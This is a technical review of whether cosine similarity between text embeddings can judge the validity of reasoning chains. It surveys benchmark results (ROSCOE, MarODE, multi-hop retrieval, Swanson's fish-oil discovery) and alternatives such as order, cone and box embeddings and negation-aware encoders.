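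Another classifier in the same paper did accept some chains as valid. It accepted 7 of the 21 valid chains in a test set of 200, along with 31 invalid ones. Its accuracy was 78 per cent, while rejecting every chain would have scored 89.5 per cent. Accuracy is an unfair measure here, since a checker that rejects everything is useless. But only 18 per cent of the accepted chains were valid, compared with 10.5 per cent of the whole test set, and with only 21 valid chains that improvement could be chance. Jhamtani and Clark's classifier had an AUC of 0.89 on what seem to be the same 998 chains, so the chains themselves are not too hard to classify.

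### Similarity to the right answer

Valid chains might move closer to the correct answer than invalid ones, even if their steps are the same size. Guo (2025), in *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, tested this on MATH, a collection of competition problems, with solutions written by the language model Qwen2.5-32B. After each step, Guo averaged the token vectors of the problem and all the steps so far, then computed the cosine similarity between that average and the average for the correct answer.

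The similarity generally rose as the solution went on, whether the final answer was right or wrong, and the two average curves were hard to tell apart. The test gave similarity an advantage by using the correct answer, which a real checker would not have. It was also unusual in that it often compared a short number with a page of algebra. The paper shows average curves but gives no AUC, so a weak signal could still exist. Some of the correct answers may also have come from bad steps, as in the sponge chain.

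A different measurement on the same problems did separate the groups. Guo had another model, Qwen3-8B, read each solution step by step and measured its uncertainty about each token of the answer. The average uncertainty fell steadily for solutions with correct answers, but fell less, stayed level or rose for those with wrong answers. This measurement also requires the correct answer, so for now it is useful for research but not for checking solutions. Still, it suggests that the solutions contained information about correctness that the cosine did not reflect.

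High similarity between the last steps can even be a sign of a wrong answer. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) found that the last transitions between a model's internal states were slightly shorter in solutions with wrong answers than in solutions with right ones, by both cosine and Euclidean distance.

### Eighteen metrics and twelve kinds of damage

The broadest test of such scores comes from Golovneva, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *ROSCOE*, a suite of 18 metrics for step-by-step reasoning. Researchers still use it, for example in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?* (2026). The metrics fall into four groups:

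- Semantic alignment uses embeddings of steps and tokens. The metric "Faithfulness-Step" finds the source sentence most similar to each step and averages these similarities over the chain.
- Semantic similarity mostly embeds whole texts. "Info-Chain" is the cosine between the entire chain and the entire source, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- Logical inference uses an entailment model to look for contradictions, either between two steps or between a step and the source.
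- Language coherence uses a language model to measure how predictable the text is, and a classifier to check its grammar.

None of the metrics rewards similarity between consecutive steps. "Repetition-Step" compares the steps with each other, but it lowers a chain's score when two of them are very similar, because the later one probably repeats the earlier. The consecutive-similarity check instead gives a chain a higher score when neighboring steps are similar.

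Golovneva and colleagues took human-written chains, damaged half of them, each in one of twelve ways, and measured how well each metric separated the damaged chains from the intact ones. They report Somers' D, which for a yes-or-no label equals 2 × AUC − 1. The table converts their values to AUC for EntailmentBank, a collection of science explanations that combine facts step by step into a conclusion. The general encoder is all-mpnet-base-v2, a widely used model.

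| Change to the chain | General encoder, steps against source | General encoder, whole chain against source | Specially trained encoder, whole chain against source | Entailment model, contradiction with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated step added | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.64 |
| Step removed | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.53 |
| Two steps swapped | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| Steps shuffled | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.58 |
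| Step negated | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| Named thing replaced | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

With the general encoder, similarity to the source detected steps taken from unrelated chains well, just as it had detected Sinha's answers taken from other questions. It performed close to chance on negated, swapped and missing steps.

The choice of encoder mattered for negation, as it did in Frias's audit. SimCSE, another encoder that Golovneva and colleagues used without further training, reached 0.76 for negated steps when comparing the whole chain with the source. It was still at 0.51 for swapped steps and 0.49 for shuffled ones.

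Shuffling premises does not change what they entail, so low values for order are not always a fault, although a chain that states its conclusion before its reasons is harder to follow. Removing a step is more serious because the conclusion may depend on the missing fact. Golovneva and colleagues report that their metrics did not consistently detect missing steps across datasets without a correct chain for comparison.

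The entailment model tested for contradictions, which explains its results. It detected most negated steps because a negated step usually contradicts something in the source. A missing step creates no contradiction, and neither does a conclusion that merely fails to follow. For example, "sponges eat krill and plankton" is consistent with both facts in the sponge chain. The group's name, logical inference, therefore covers more than a search for contradictions can test.

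The specially trained encoder performed by far the best, and its scores are also cosine similarities. Golovneva and colleagues continued SimCSE's training on examples that paired each source with its intact chain and with a damaged chain as a close but wrong match. Cosine scores can therefore respond strongly to damaged reasoning when the encoder is trained to detect it. But the same program introduced the same kinds of damage into the training and test examples, so the encoder may have learned patterns specific to that program. It also did less well on ProofWriter, a collection of artificial logic puzzles, with an AUC of 0.73 for negated steps and 0.62 for swapped ones.

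Naturally occurring errors were harder to detect than planted ones. Five experts marked errors such as missing steps and contradictions in chains, mostly written by GPT-3, from five question sets. Golovneva and colleagues describe most correlations with these judgements as moderate. The summary figures are higher, with a Somers' D of up to 0.82 for embedding metrics, but each is the highest value over all the error types in a dataset. In the dataset that produced the 0.82, only two of 210 chains contained a repetition and four a hallucination, so that figure may depend on a handful of chains.

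### New damage, lower scores

Nandi, Saxena and Chakraborty (2026), in *Markovian ODE-guided scoring can assess the quality of offline reasoning traces*, tested the same suite on errors that its training had not covered. Five language models generated reasoning about 8,600 claims, mostly by politicians, that fact-checkers had rated. A program then damaged each piece of reasoning in zero to six ways, chosen at random from fourteen, to test whether scores fell as damage increased.

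Valid and invalid chains scored almost the same. Somers' D was between 0.10 and 0.14 for ROSCOE's two groups of embedding scores, and below 0.05 for its contradiction checks. When damage has several levels and ties are rare, a D of 0.13 means that the less damaged of two texts scores higher about 56 or 57 per cent of the time.

Nandi and colleagues conclude that ROSCOE's metrics are closely tied to the damage they were designed to detect. That is probably right, but the figures also fell partly because they were reported differently. The headline figures in *ROSCOE* are for the best metric on the kind of damage it detects best, whereas the new figures cover a random mixture of damage. Some of the new damage is surface noise, which a measure of logic should ignore.

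The paper's own score, MarODE, did better, with a D between 0.24 and 0.29, and most of its success came from a part that uses cosines between steps. This is the best recent result for anything close to consecutive similarity. For each step, the program computes the cosine with every other step and turns the values into probabilities, so that a random walk is more likely to move to a similar step. It then simulates 256 of these walks over the chain. The score is the share of moves that land on a neighbouring step.

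Such a score is close to 1 only if each step in the chain is much more similar to its neighbours than to the steps further away. In a chain of four identical steps, every destination is equally likely, so on average only half of the moves land on a neighbour. The method therefore favours gradual progress over repetition. But reversing a chain keeps the same neighbours, so the reversed Fido chain would score essentially the same as the valid original.

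By itself, this part had a D of 0.17 to 0.29 on the damaged texts. A D of 0.29 means that it ranked about 64 per cent of pairs correctly. Some of the damage disrupted the overall structure of the reasoning, which a measure based on step positions is well suited to detecting.

Human ratings are a better test, and the results varied by subject. Three experts rated 600 chains, 150 from each of four collections, on qualities including logical progression, clarity and lack of repetition. The walk-based part had a D of 0.21 on the logic puzzles in ProofWriter, 0.18 on school mathematics and 0.13 on general-knowledge questions. On EntailmentBank, where each step is supposed to follow from earlier facts, it was 0.03. ROSCOE's semantic alignment group did worse there, at −0.10, meaning chains with higher scores tended to get slightly lower ratings.

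### A difference in averages and a decision about one chain

Even a clear difference between two groups may not help someone judge a single chain, partly because they need a threshold. Golovneva and colleagues found that the scores of intact and damaged chains were often well separated within a dataset but overlapped between datasets. For repeated steps, an Info-Chain threshold of about 0.95 worked on EntailmentBank but would have flagged almost every chain on eQASC, including the intact ones. A user with one chain and no labelled examples of the same kind would not know which threshold to use.

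The scores of valid and invalid chains overlap even with a suitable threshold, so certifying a chain as valid requires much better separation than ranking it above an invalid one. Suppose that the two groups' scores form bell curves of equal width, and that a user wants 90 per cent of the accepted chains to be valid. On eQASC, where 26 per cent of chains are valid, the search engine's AUC of 0.74 would require a threshold so high that only about one valid chain in 430 passed. With the classifier's AUC of 0.87, about one in five would pass. On eOBQA, where valid chains are rarer, only about one in eleven would pass, even with the classifier's AUC of 0.89. Real scores may not form bell curves, and their upper tails could separate the groups better or worse than this.

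Word overlap helped somewhat with the easier task of choosing the best of several chains. For each question in eQASC, Jhamtani and Clark took the highest-ranked of up to ten candidate chains. That chain was valid for 47 per cent of the questions when ranked by the search engine's score, and for 55 per cent when ranked by the classifier that read the full text. No score could have achieved more than 76 per cent, because the other 24 per cent of questions had no valid candidates.

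## Does a low score mean the chain is broken?

A low score does not prove that a chain is broken, because a good chain can join documents on very different subjects. Some chains are valuable because nobody has written about the two subjects together.

### Fish oil and Raynaud's

People with Raynaud's phenomenon are unusually sensitive to cold. Blood flow to their fingers and toes drops, and the skin can turn white and then blue. In 1986, Don Swanson of the University of Chicago's Graduate Library School argued from published articles that fish oil might help them. Swanson (1989), in *Verification of Results That Logically Related Noninteractive Literatures Are Potential Sources*, recalls that two separate sets of articles together implied this hypothesis, which nobody had proposed before. Gordon and Dumais (1998), in *Using Latent Semantic Indexing for Literature Based Discovery*, describe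 a link through blood viscosity, the resistance of blood to flowing:

1. Fish oil reduces blood viscosity.
2. High blood viscosity is one of the reasons Raynaud's patients have symptoms.
3. So fish oil might help Raynaud's patients.

The first premise came from research on fish oil and the second from research on Raynaud's. As in the forest-fire chain, neither premise is enough to support the conclusion alone.

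The chain gives good reason to think that fish oil might help, but it does not entail that it does. The fall in viscosity could be too small to matter, or another effect of fish oil could cancel the benefit. Gordon and Dumais note that discoveries of this kind are hypotheses, and that confirming them takes conventional research.

Within a few years, *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) reported a trial in which 32 patients were randomly given fish oil or olive oil. The researchers exposed the patients to cold and timed how long it took for blood flow in a finger to stop. In the fish-oil group, the median time rose from about 31 minutes to about 47 after six weeks. Among patients with primary Raynaud's, which occurs without another disease, the researchers could no longer trigger an attack in 5 of 11 on fish oil, compared with 1 of 9 on olive oil.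 They found no benefit in secondary Raynaud's, which accompanies other diseases.

Swanson reasonably took the trial as support for his broader claim that unconnected literatures can yield new knowledge. But the researchers also found a difference between primary and secondary Raynaud's that the chain could not have predicted. They measured blood pressure and blood flow in the fingers, so their results do not show that lower viscosity was the cause. The trial was small, and a later summary, EBSCO's *Natural treatments for Raynaud's phenomenon*, still calls the evidence for supplements such as fish oil preliminary.

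The similarity score of the two subjects depends on the embedding. In the simplest kind, each term's vector records which documents contain it. Cohen and Schvaneveldt (2010), in *The Trajectory of Scientific Discovery*, point out that two terms that share no documents then have a cosine of 0. Until some article mentioned both Raynaud's and fish oil, their score would have been 0, as if they were unrelated.

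Cohen and Schvaneveldt's method builds each term's vector from the terms that appear alongside it, so two terms can have similar vectors without appearing together. They added 9.6 million medical abstracts to the model year by year. The cosine similarity between "raynaud" and "eicosapentaenoic", the name of a fatty acid in fish oil, began to rise before any abstract contained both words. It rose more than the similarity between "raynaud" and "kuru", a disease they chose because they could think of no connection between it and Raynaud's.

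A broader test used 2,000 random terms and, for each, the ten closest terms that had never appeared with it. Nearly 40 per cent of these pairs appeared together in later years. So a better embedding can pick up some indirect links, although common words may appear together by chance, and two terms appearing in the same abstract does not mean one claim supports another.

Cosine similarity can also suggest possible links between two subjects. Gordon and Dumais applied latent semantic analysis to 560 records that mentioned Raynaud's and listed the terms closest to it. "Blood" came ninth, with a cosine of 0.583, but "article" came second, at 0.950, probably because the database labels its records "journal article". *Toward discovery support systems* (Gordon and Lindsay, 1996) had earlier replicated Swanson's discovery with word counts, which led first to "blood" and then to "blood viscosity".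 In both studies the program produced a list of terms, and a person with medical knowledge had to decide which were worth following.

### Documents that a question needs but does not resemble

Programs that search for evidence have a related problem with multi-hop questions, whose answers need facts from two or more documents. Dury (2026), in *Association ≠ Similarity*, gives the example of asking where the director of *Pulp Fiction* was born. One passage names the director, Quentin Tarantino, and another gives his birthplace, Knoxville, Tennessee. The second passage has little in common with a question about a film. Dury adds that a passage about a film director and one about a city's population may both be necessary even though their embeddings are far apart, but this pair is only an illustration, and Dury does not report its cosine similarity.

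Dury's remedy is to learn which passages belong together by training a small neural network, f, on pairs of passages that annotators marked as necessary for the same question. The network moves each passage's embedding, and contrastive training pulls the moved embeddings of paired passages together. Ordinary encoders are trained with the same kind of loss, but on pairs of passages with similar content.

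To answer a question, the program first retrieves the 100 passages with the highest cosine similarity to it. It then gives each passage an association score:

association = ½ [f(q) · p + f(p) · q]

where q and p are the embeddings of the question and the passage, both scaled to length 1. The final score is the average of the association score and the ordinary cosine. A passage with a cosine of 0.40 and an association score of 0.80 gets 0.60, which puts it ahead of a passage with 0.55 on both.

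Dury tested this on 7,405 questions from HotpotQA, each of which needs two passages from a collection of 66,581. On average, plain cosine search placed 83.1 per cent of the needed passages in its top five, and the new method placed 91.6 per cent. Most of the gain came from questions where plain search had missed at least one passage. For those, the figure rose from 46.8 to about 74 per cent. The new method moved one passage, about the Theatre of the Absurd, from 65th place to second.

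However, the network's training data included the correct passage pairs for the test questions. When Dury trained it only on pairs from other questions, its overall score was 83.2 per cent, almost the same as the 83.1 for plain search. On MuSiQue, a harder collection with questions of two to four hops, this version scored 7.6 points lower than plain search. The method can therefore help with a fixed collection whose links people have already marked, but it is little help in judging a new chain.

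The gap widens as questions need more documents. *DeFT-RAG* (Kang and Li, 2026) gives the example of a question about where Greyhound buses leave from in the city where the performer of *Darlings* formed. *Darlings* is an album by Kevin Drew, who formed Broken Social Scene in Toronto, where the buses leave from the Toronto Coach Terminal. The question mentions neither Drew nor Toronto, and plain similarity search returned passages about greyhound dogs, a model of coach and a person named Darling.

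On MuSiQue, a search for the five most similar passages found all the necessary evidence for 46 per cent of two-hop questions but only 7 per cent of three-hop ones. If each necessary passage were equally likely to be found, independently of the others, the three-hop figure would be about 31 per cent. The shortfall suggests that passages further along the chain are harder to find from the original question.

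Kang and Li's own program searches for the answer to one small question at a time and puts each answer into the next question. Once it has found Kevin Drew's name, for example, it can search for where his band formed. Using the same embedding model, it found the full evidence for 46 per cent of three-hop questions. Part of the improvement may come from a second model that selects relevant passages from the top ten, but the program could also search for names that the original question left out.

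A passage can also match a name in the question and belong to the wrong chain. *BRIDGERAG* (Bacellar, 2026) gives the example of a question asking who is married to the actor who played the Terminator. A passage about the 1984 film matches the name, but the next document the chain needs is one that describes Maria Shriver as Arnold Schwarzenegger's wife. A language model that compared the question with each candidate scored the film passage higher, so this mistake is not limited to cosine similarity. When the same model was also given the bridge document, a passage about Schwarzenegger, it scored the Shriver passage higher.

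Bacellar measured the effect on 1,000 questions from another collection, 2WikiMultiHopQA, using the same pool of candidates for each method. Ranking by cosine put 89.1 per cent of the necessary passages in the top five. A language model that read the question and the candidate reached 94.4 per cent, and giving it the bridge document as well raised this to 95.3 per cent. Almost all of this last gain came from the 235 questions with parallel chains, where the improvement was 2.6 points. On MuSiQue, the bridge document made no significant difference.

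All these retrieval results come from comparing a question with a document. Dury trained the network on pairs of passages, but the program uses it to score passages against the question. The results therefore show that a necessary document can be far from the question, but not that it is far from the document before it. Neighbouring documents in these chains often share a name. For example, one passage links *Darlings* to Kevin Drew, and the next links Drew to Toronto.

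When Dury trained the same network on 50,000 pairs of passages that were close in embedding space, the share of necessary passages in the top five fell to 81.0 per cent, below plain search. Being similar is therefore a different relation from being necessary for the same answer, at least in this collection. Bacellar found that the bridge document helped slightly more when its cosine similarity to the second necessary passage was high, but the correlation was only 0.10 on MuSiQue and was not significant on 2WikiMultiHopQA.

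These experiments do not show how often a good chain contains a low-scoring link. A low score is still a reason to read the two documents and look for what connects them. In Jhamtani and Clark's suit of armour example, the missing fact was what armour is made of, and a reader who noticed the gap could supply it. If both documents already contain the connection, as in the blood viscosity example, the reader doesn't need to add anything.

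### Narrowing a large collection

Cosine similarity works well for choosing which documents to examine more closely, because a program can compute each text's embedding once and then compare millions of pairs quickly. *LLM-Assisted Discovery of Typed Semantic Links for Ontology Network Construction* (Hayouni, Samuel and Algergawy, 2026) used it this way to connect 33 ontologies, which are formal catalogues of a field's concepts and their relations. The fields included machine learning and microscopy, and the aim was to find specific relations between concepts, such as a data set providing data for an algorithm.

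There were about 800,000 possible pairs of concepts, too many for a language model to examine at reasonable cost. The program grouped the concepts by their embeddings and, within each group, kept the pairs whose cosine similarity was in the top tenth. This left about 95,000 pairs. The language model GPT-4o then proposed a relation for each pair and gave a reason. Experts checked 429 of these relations and accepted 344, or 80 per cent.

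Hayouni and colleagues then tested whether five similarity measures could predict the experts' verdicts on the 429 pairs. The AUCs ranged from 0.485 to 0.511, so all five did about as well as guessing. Sentence-BERT, a widely used encoder, scored exactly 0.500.

Similarity could still have contained information about which concepts were related, because the filter had already removed the low scorers. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 pairs have high similarity and that 80 of them are valid, while only 90 of the other 900 are. Knowing which group a pair belongs to is very useful, and that alone would give an AUC of about 0.72. But if a filter keeps only the top 100, whose scores are all much alike, the score may no longer separate the 80 valid pairs from the 20 invalid ones. The search-engine score on Jhamtani and Clark's smaller collection probably dropped for the same reason.

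Hayouni and colleagues' figures fit this explanation. When they added 500 randomly chosen pairs and counted them as invalid, Sentence-BERT's AUC rose to 0.673. Nobody checked the random pairs, though, so some may have been related.

Another reason to expect a poor result on the 429 pairs is that the experts judged whether the relation GPT-4o proposed was correct, while the similarity measures compared only the concepts. If GPT-4o had the right pair but reversed the roles of provider and consumer, the similarity would not change, so even a measure that perfectly recognised related concepts would miss the error.

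The study divides the work sensibly, but it has two weaknesses. Nobody examined the roughly 700,000 discarded pairs, so the filter may have lost many valid relations, including surprising ones like Swanson's. Also, a fifth of the relations that GPT-4o proposed were wrong, and it took experts to find the errors.

Filtering by similarity also favours entries of the same kind. In *BMGQ*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried to build chains of evidence by starting from Japan Airlines and repeatedly adding entries with similar embeddings. They got a list of other airlines. This is useful for grouping documents by theme, but it would not lead to the aircraft an airline flies or the reforms that changed it. Qiu and colleagues therefore switched to using an entailment model to check whether a sentence supported a specific relation between two entries.

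### Duplicates, changes of subject and shared approaches

Near-duplicates have similar embeddings, so cosine similarity is a good way to find candidates for removal or reuse. The final decision should not be based on similarity, because duplicate filters can drop documents that disagree. Kang and Li's program takes a safer approach by storing answers to earlier small questions, using similarity to find the few stored questions closest to a new one, and using a second model to check whether any of them means the same thing. Over 1,000 MuSiQue questions, it reused stored answers for 23 per cent of the small questions, with no loss of accuracy.

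A sudden fall in similarity can also reveal a change of subject. Golovneva and colleagues' test supports this use, since a general encoder detected most steps taken from unrelated chains. A fall would correctly indicate a change of subject in Swanson's chain too, which moves from a food supplement to a circulatory disorder, but that change is not a flaw in the reasoning.

Similarity can also help tell whether two solutions to the same problem take the same approach. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) use it to keep a model's solutions varied while the model learns from its own output. They took 60 competition mathematics problems with 64 solutions each and ranked pairs of solutions by cosine similarity. A language model from a different developer then judged whether the solutions in each pair used the same mathematical approach.

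The judge's labels matched the cosine similarity on 83.9 per cent of the pairs. The judge labelled 77.2 per cent of the high-similarity pairs the same and 90.6 per cent of the low-similarity pairs different. But Zhou and colleagues sampled only from the top and bottom thirds of the ranking. The middle third would presumably have been harder, so agreement over all pairs would probably be lower. The judge was also a language model rather than a mathematician.

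Another test supports the claim that the score reflects more than wording. Zhou and colleagues had a language model reword 300 solutions while keeping every step. The reworded versions had an average cosine similarity of 0.834 with their originals, compared with 0.681 between different solutions to the same problem.

Zhou and colleagues use a vote among the model's solutions, rather than similarity, to decide which answers to favour, because two solutions can share an approach and make the same mistake. Solutions with the most common answer get a higher reward. Similarity only adjusts the reward within the majority and minority groups, so that an unusual solution gets a higher reward than a near-copy. When the researchers increased the weight on novelty until the most unusual minority solutions could get a higher reward than the least unusual majority ones, the model's accuracy on its first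 attempt at MATH problems fell from 79.8 to 36.4 per cent. It had been 67.4 per cent before any of this training.

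## Can embeddings be built to carry logical relations?

Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it gives "a spaniel is a dog" and "a dog is a spaniel" the same score. Some other ways of comparing vectors depend on their order. Researchers have also tried keeping cosine similarity and training the encoder to respond to logical words, or leaving the encoder unchanged and handling the logic outside it.

### Points, cones and boxes

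Vendrov, Kiros and colleagues (2015), in *Order-Embeddings of Images and Language*, gave each concept a vector of non-negative numbers, small for general concepts and large for specific ones. Concept A entails concept B (everything that is an A is also a B) when

aᵢ ≥ bᵢ in every position i

Suppose that "mammal" is embedded as (1, 2), "dog" as (3, 2) and "spaniel" as (4, 5), and that one term entails another when both of its numbers are at least as large as the other's. Then "spaniel" entails "dog", and "dog" entails "mammal". "Spaniel" must therefore entail "mammal" too, and it does, since 4 ≥ 1 and 5 ≥ 2. "Dog" does not entail "spaniel", because 3 is less than 4. If "poodle" is (5, 3), it also entails "dog", but neither breed entails the other.

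For training, the method needs a measure of how badly a pair fails:

penalty = Σ max(0, bᵢ − aᵢ)²

The penalty is 0 for "spaniel entails dog" and 1² + 3² = 10 for "dog entails spaniel". Training moves the vectors until true pairs have a penalty near 0 and false pairs have a penalty above a set margin.

Vendrov and colleagues tested this on WordNet, a database that arranges about 82,000 concepts in a hierarchy. They held back 4,000 true pairs and made false ones by replacing one concept in a true pair with a random concept. Order embeddings classified 90.6 per cent of the pairs correctly, compared with 84.2 per cent for the same set-up using cosine similarity. The test probably understates the advantage of order embeddings, because a random replacement seldom produces a reversed pair such as "dog entails spaniel", which cosine cannot detect. But a program that only followed known links from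 concept to concept, with no learning, scored 88.2 per cent.

Order embeddings can run out of room. The region below a concept contains every point whose numbers are all at least as large, so it stretches to infinity and overlaps heavily with other regions. Ganea, Bécigneul and Hofmann (2018), in *Hyperbolic Entailment Cones for Learning Hierarchical Embeddings*, replaced these regions with cones in hyperbolic space, where volume grows exponentially with distance from the centre. That suits a hierarchy, in which the number of concepts can multiply at every level. Each concept has a cone that opens away from the centre, and its subconcepts belong inside it. For a concept at distance r from the centre (with r below 1), the angle between the cone's axis and its edge is

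arcsin[K(1 − r²)/r]

With K = 0.1, the angle is about 29 degrees at r = 0.2 and 9 degrees at r = 0.5, so specific concepts get narrow cones. Ganea and colleagues proved that this formula makes the cones nest. If "dog" lies in the cone of "mammal", then anything in the cone of "dog", such as "spaniel", also lies in the cone of "mammal".

Their experiment shows how far a trained model can fall short of what such a theorem guarantees. The training data always included WordNet's direct links, from which every indirect link follows. The models then had to recognise indirect links they had not seen. The table gives F1 scores for vectors of ten numbers. An F1 score combines the share of predicted links that are right with the share of true links found.

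| Indirect links included in training | Order embeddings | Hyperbolic cones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 32.2 |
| 10% | 69.7 | 85.9 |
| 25% | 79.4 | 91.0 |
| 50% | 84.1 | 94.4 |

A program that followed the direct links would score 100 in every row. The geometry guarantees the indirect links only if training places every direct link exactly, and evidently it did not. The cones' advantage may also come partly from where training started. Cones in ordinary flat space did about as well as the hyperbolic ones when the flat cones' vectors started from positions learned in hyperbolic space.

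Order embeddings also cannot represent concepts that exclude each other, because any two of their regions overlap. In *Probabilistic Embedding of Knowledge Graphs with Box Lattice Measures*, Vilnis, Li and colleagues (2018) examined an extension of order embeddings that treats the size of a region as a probability. They proved that for a broad class of these probability measures, learning that one concept applies can never make another less likely, even when the two concepts are "plant" and "dog".

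One alternative is to give each concept a box, with a lower and an upper limit in every dimension. A entails B when A's box is inside B's, and the probability of B given A is the share of A's box that B's covers. In one dimension, "mammal" might run from 0.1 to 0.7, "dog" from 0.2 to 0.4 and "plant" from 0.8 to 0.95. A dog is then certain to be a mammal, a mammal has a one-in-three chance of being a dog, and a plant has no chance of being one.

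A program can also combine conditions by taking the space where their boxes overlap. In a small made-up world of 19 concepts, the trained boxes gave an animal or plant a 0.12 chance of being a grizzly bear. This rose to 0.38 for a brown omnivore and fell to 0 for anything white, although the training data covered only single concepts and pairs. On WordNet, boxes scored 92.2 per cent. No box can represent "not a dog", because the space outside a box is not a box, but the program can still calculate probabilities for negated concepts by adding and subtracting volumes.

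### From classes to arguments

A chain of documents is made of whole sentences rather than single concepts. Vendrov and colleagues also trained a network to turn sentences into order embeddings, using 570,000 sentence pairs labelled for entailment. For example, "woman walking her dog in a park" should entail "dog in a park" but not "old woman". The method got 88.6 per cent of test pairs right, compared with 79.3 per cent with cosine. An ordinary classifier that received both sentences' vectors from another encoder reached 87.7 per cent, so most of the gain seems to come from dropping cosine rather than from using order embeddings in particular. The order test can only separate entailment from everything else, so it cannot tell a contradiction from a sentence that the premise neither entails nor contradicts.

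The sentence version also lacks the property most useful for a chain, which is that if two consecutive steps pass the test, the direct step from the first item to the last passes too. All its vectors have length 1, and two different vectors of the same length can never pass the exact test, because the one with larger numbers would be longer. The program therefore accepts any pair whose penalty is below a threshold. Small violations can add up, so when two steps each just pass, the direct step can have as much as four times the permitted penalty.

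An argument with several premises needs a way to combine them. The natural way in order embeddings is to take the larger number in each position of their vectors, and Vendrov and colleagues found that this roughly corresponded to combining the content of captions and images. In principle, this method can represent real inferences, such as "The valve is open, and if the valve is open the pump runs, so the pump runs." Each position can stand for one possible situation, with a 1 if the statement rules it out.

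| Statement | Open, running | Open, stopped | Closed, running | Closed, stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The valve is open | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| If the valve is open, the pump runs | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Both premises combined | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The pump runs | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Neither premise alone passes the test against the conclusion, but their combined row does. However, the row doubles in length with each added yes-or-no fact, so two facts need four positions and twenty need more than a million. Someone also has to work out what each statement rules out, which is most of the logical reasoning. The experiments with order embeddings, cones and boxes used single concepts and pairs for training, and none tested whether a learned space could support arguments like this one.

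Quantifiers are another problem because they can reverse the direction of an entailment. "A spaniel barked" entails "a dog barked", but "every dog barked" entails "every spaniel barked". Knowing that spaniels are dogs is therefore not enough to tell which way the inference runs. Premises can also create a class inclusion that holds only within one argument. "All the lawyers voted for the plan" puts the lawyers among the plan's supporters, but a space with one fixed place for "lawyer" cannot record this without affecting every other argument about lawyers. These geometries are much better suited to checking that a spaniel is a mammal than to checking what follows from a page of premises.

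### Training on negation and hedging

A more modest aim is to keep cosine similarity but train the encoder to give a sentence and its denial less similar embeddings. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* reports an attempt to do this with all-mpnet-base-v2, the general encoder from Golovneva and colleagues' tests. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to write four negated and two hedged versions of each of about 31,000 sentences. The negations included "is not flying", "there is no plane", "non-flying" and "is grounded". Contrastive training then moved the embeddings of the hedged versions closer to that of the original sentence and those of the negated versions further away.

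In the paper's example, the cosine between "Global warming is a hoax" and "Global warming is real" fell from 0.81 to 0.39 after training. A sentence stating that there is no doubt about global warming became more similar to "Global warming is real", with the cosine rising from 0.78 to 0.85, even though it contains the word "no". The encoder had therefore learned to do more than react to negative words.

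| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Queries that differ by a negation (NevIR) | 8.1 | 40.6 |
| Queries that exclude something (ExcluIR) | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| Average of four negation tests | 32.1 | 54.2 |
| Ordinary document retrieval | 43.1 | 35.8 |
| Clustering of texts by subject | 43.7 | 36.9 |
| Average of 56 general tests | 58.8 | 57.1 |

Each NevIR item has two queries and two documents, and the encoder must rank the documents correctly for both queries. Guessing would get both right 25 per cent of the time. The original encoder did much worse than that, and the retrained one still failed on most items. The general average fell only slightly, but performance on retrieval, the task for which a chain-building program most needs an encoder, fell by 17 per cent. Ralev and colleagues found a similar trade-off.

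Llama-3-8B, a language model that read the query together with both documents, scored 74.0 on NevIR without any special training. Training it on the same material raised this to 78.1 but lowered its score on school mathematics problems from 75.4 to 67.1. Most of the new errors the researchers examined were in arithmetic, not in setting up the equations. Reading the texts together explains only part of Llama-3-8B's lead over the encoder, because Llama-3-8B is also far larger.

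The choice of training pairs also limits what the new encoder could do for reasoning. Training treats "I will probably go to school" as a close match for "I will go to school" and brings their embeddings closer together. This suits search, because both sentences are relevant to the same questions. But the hedged sentence does not entail the plain one, so a reasoning chain that moves from "probably" to "certainly" has a faulty step.

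### Leaving the vectors alone

*Similarity Is Not Logic* found traces of negation in the vectors of encoders for images and text, and the remedy it describes is to change how a program uses those vectors. CLIP, a widely used encoder of this type, ranked images in almost the same order for queries such as "a dog" and "no dog", with a rank correlation of 0.94. For "no X" queries, the AUC was 0.11, so images containing the unwanted object nearly always scored higher than images without it. Five versions of CLIP with extra training on negation or word order had AUCs between 0.09 and 0.19.

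To find out why, the researchers split the vector of a two-concept query into a part built from the concepts' own vectors and a remainder. The first part dominated, so the query's score was close to the average of its concepts' scores, whichever logical word joined them. For "not A", the remainder pointed in the right direction, and magnifying it raised the AUC from 0.12 to about 0.66. For "neither A nor B", it pointed in the wrong direction, so magnifying it could not help. The vectors therefore contain some logical information, but not all of it is usable.

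The repair has four steps:

1. A language model breaks the query into concepts, marks each as wanted or unwanted, and identifies the logical word that joins them.
2. The unchanged encoder compares the image with each concept separately, and a formula turns each similarity into a value p between 0 and 1.
3. The program replaces p with 1 − p for unwanted concepts and combines the values. For "and" it uses the harmonic mean, which stays low if any value is low. For "or" it uses a mean that stays close to the highest value.
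4. It adjusts the encoder's original score for the whole query according to how far the combined value differs from a plain average of the unadjusted values.

Suppose the query is "umbrella and no person". One image has values of 0.9 for an umbrella and 0.8 for a person, and another has 0.8 and 0.1. A plain average ranks the first image higher, by 0.85 to 0.45. Subtracting each person value from 1 gives 0.9 and 0.2 for the first image, with a harmonic mean of 0.33, and 0.8 and 0.9 for the second, with a harmonic mean of 0.85. With the paper's settings for CLIP, the first image's score falls by about 0.08 and the second's rises by about 0.06.

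The repair raised CLIP's accuracy from 58.3 to 85.5 per cent on a test of choosing which of two captions fits an image. In many pairs, the captions contained the same concepts but different logical words. Guessing would score 50 per cent, and the best retrained encoder reached 73.2. The repair barely affected ordinary image search, because it makes no adjustment when a query contains no logical words. The gain depended on how well the encoder recognised the objects. Accuracy was 90.4 per cent when it detected every concept in the query well and 76.0 per cent when it detected at least one poorly.

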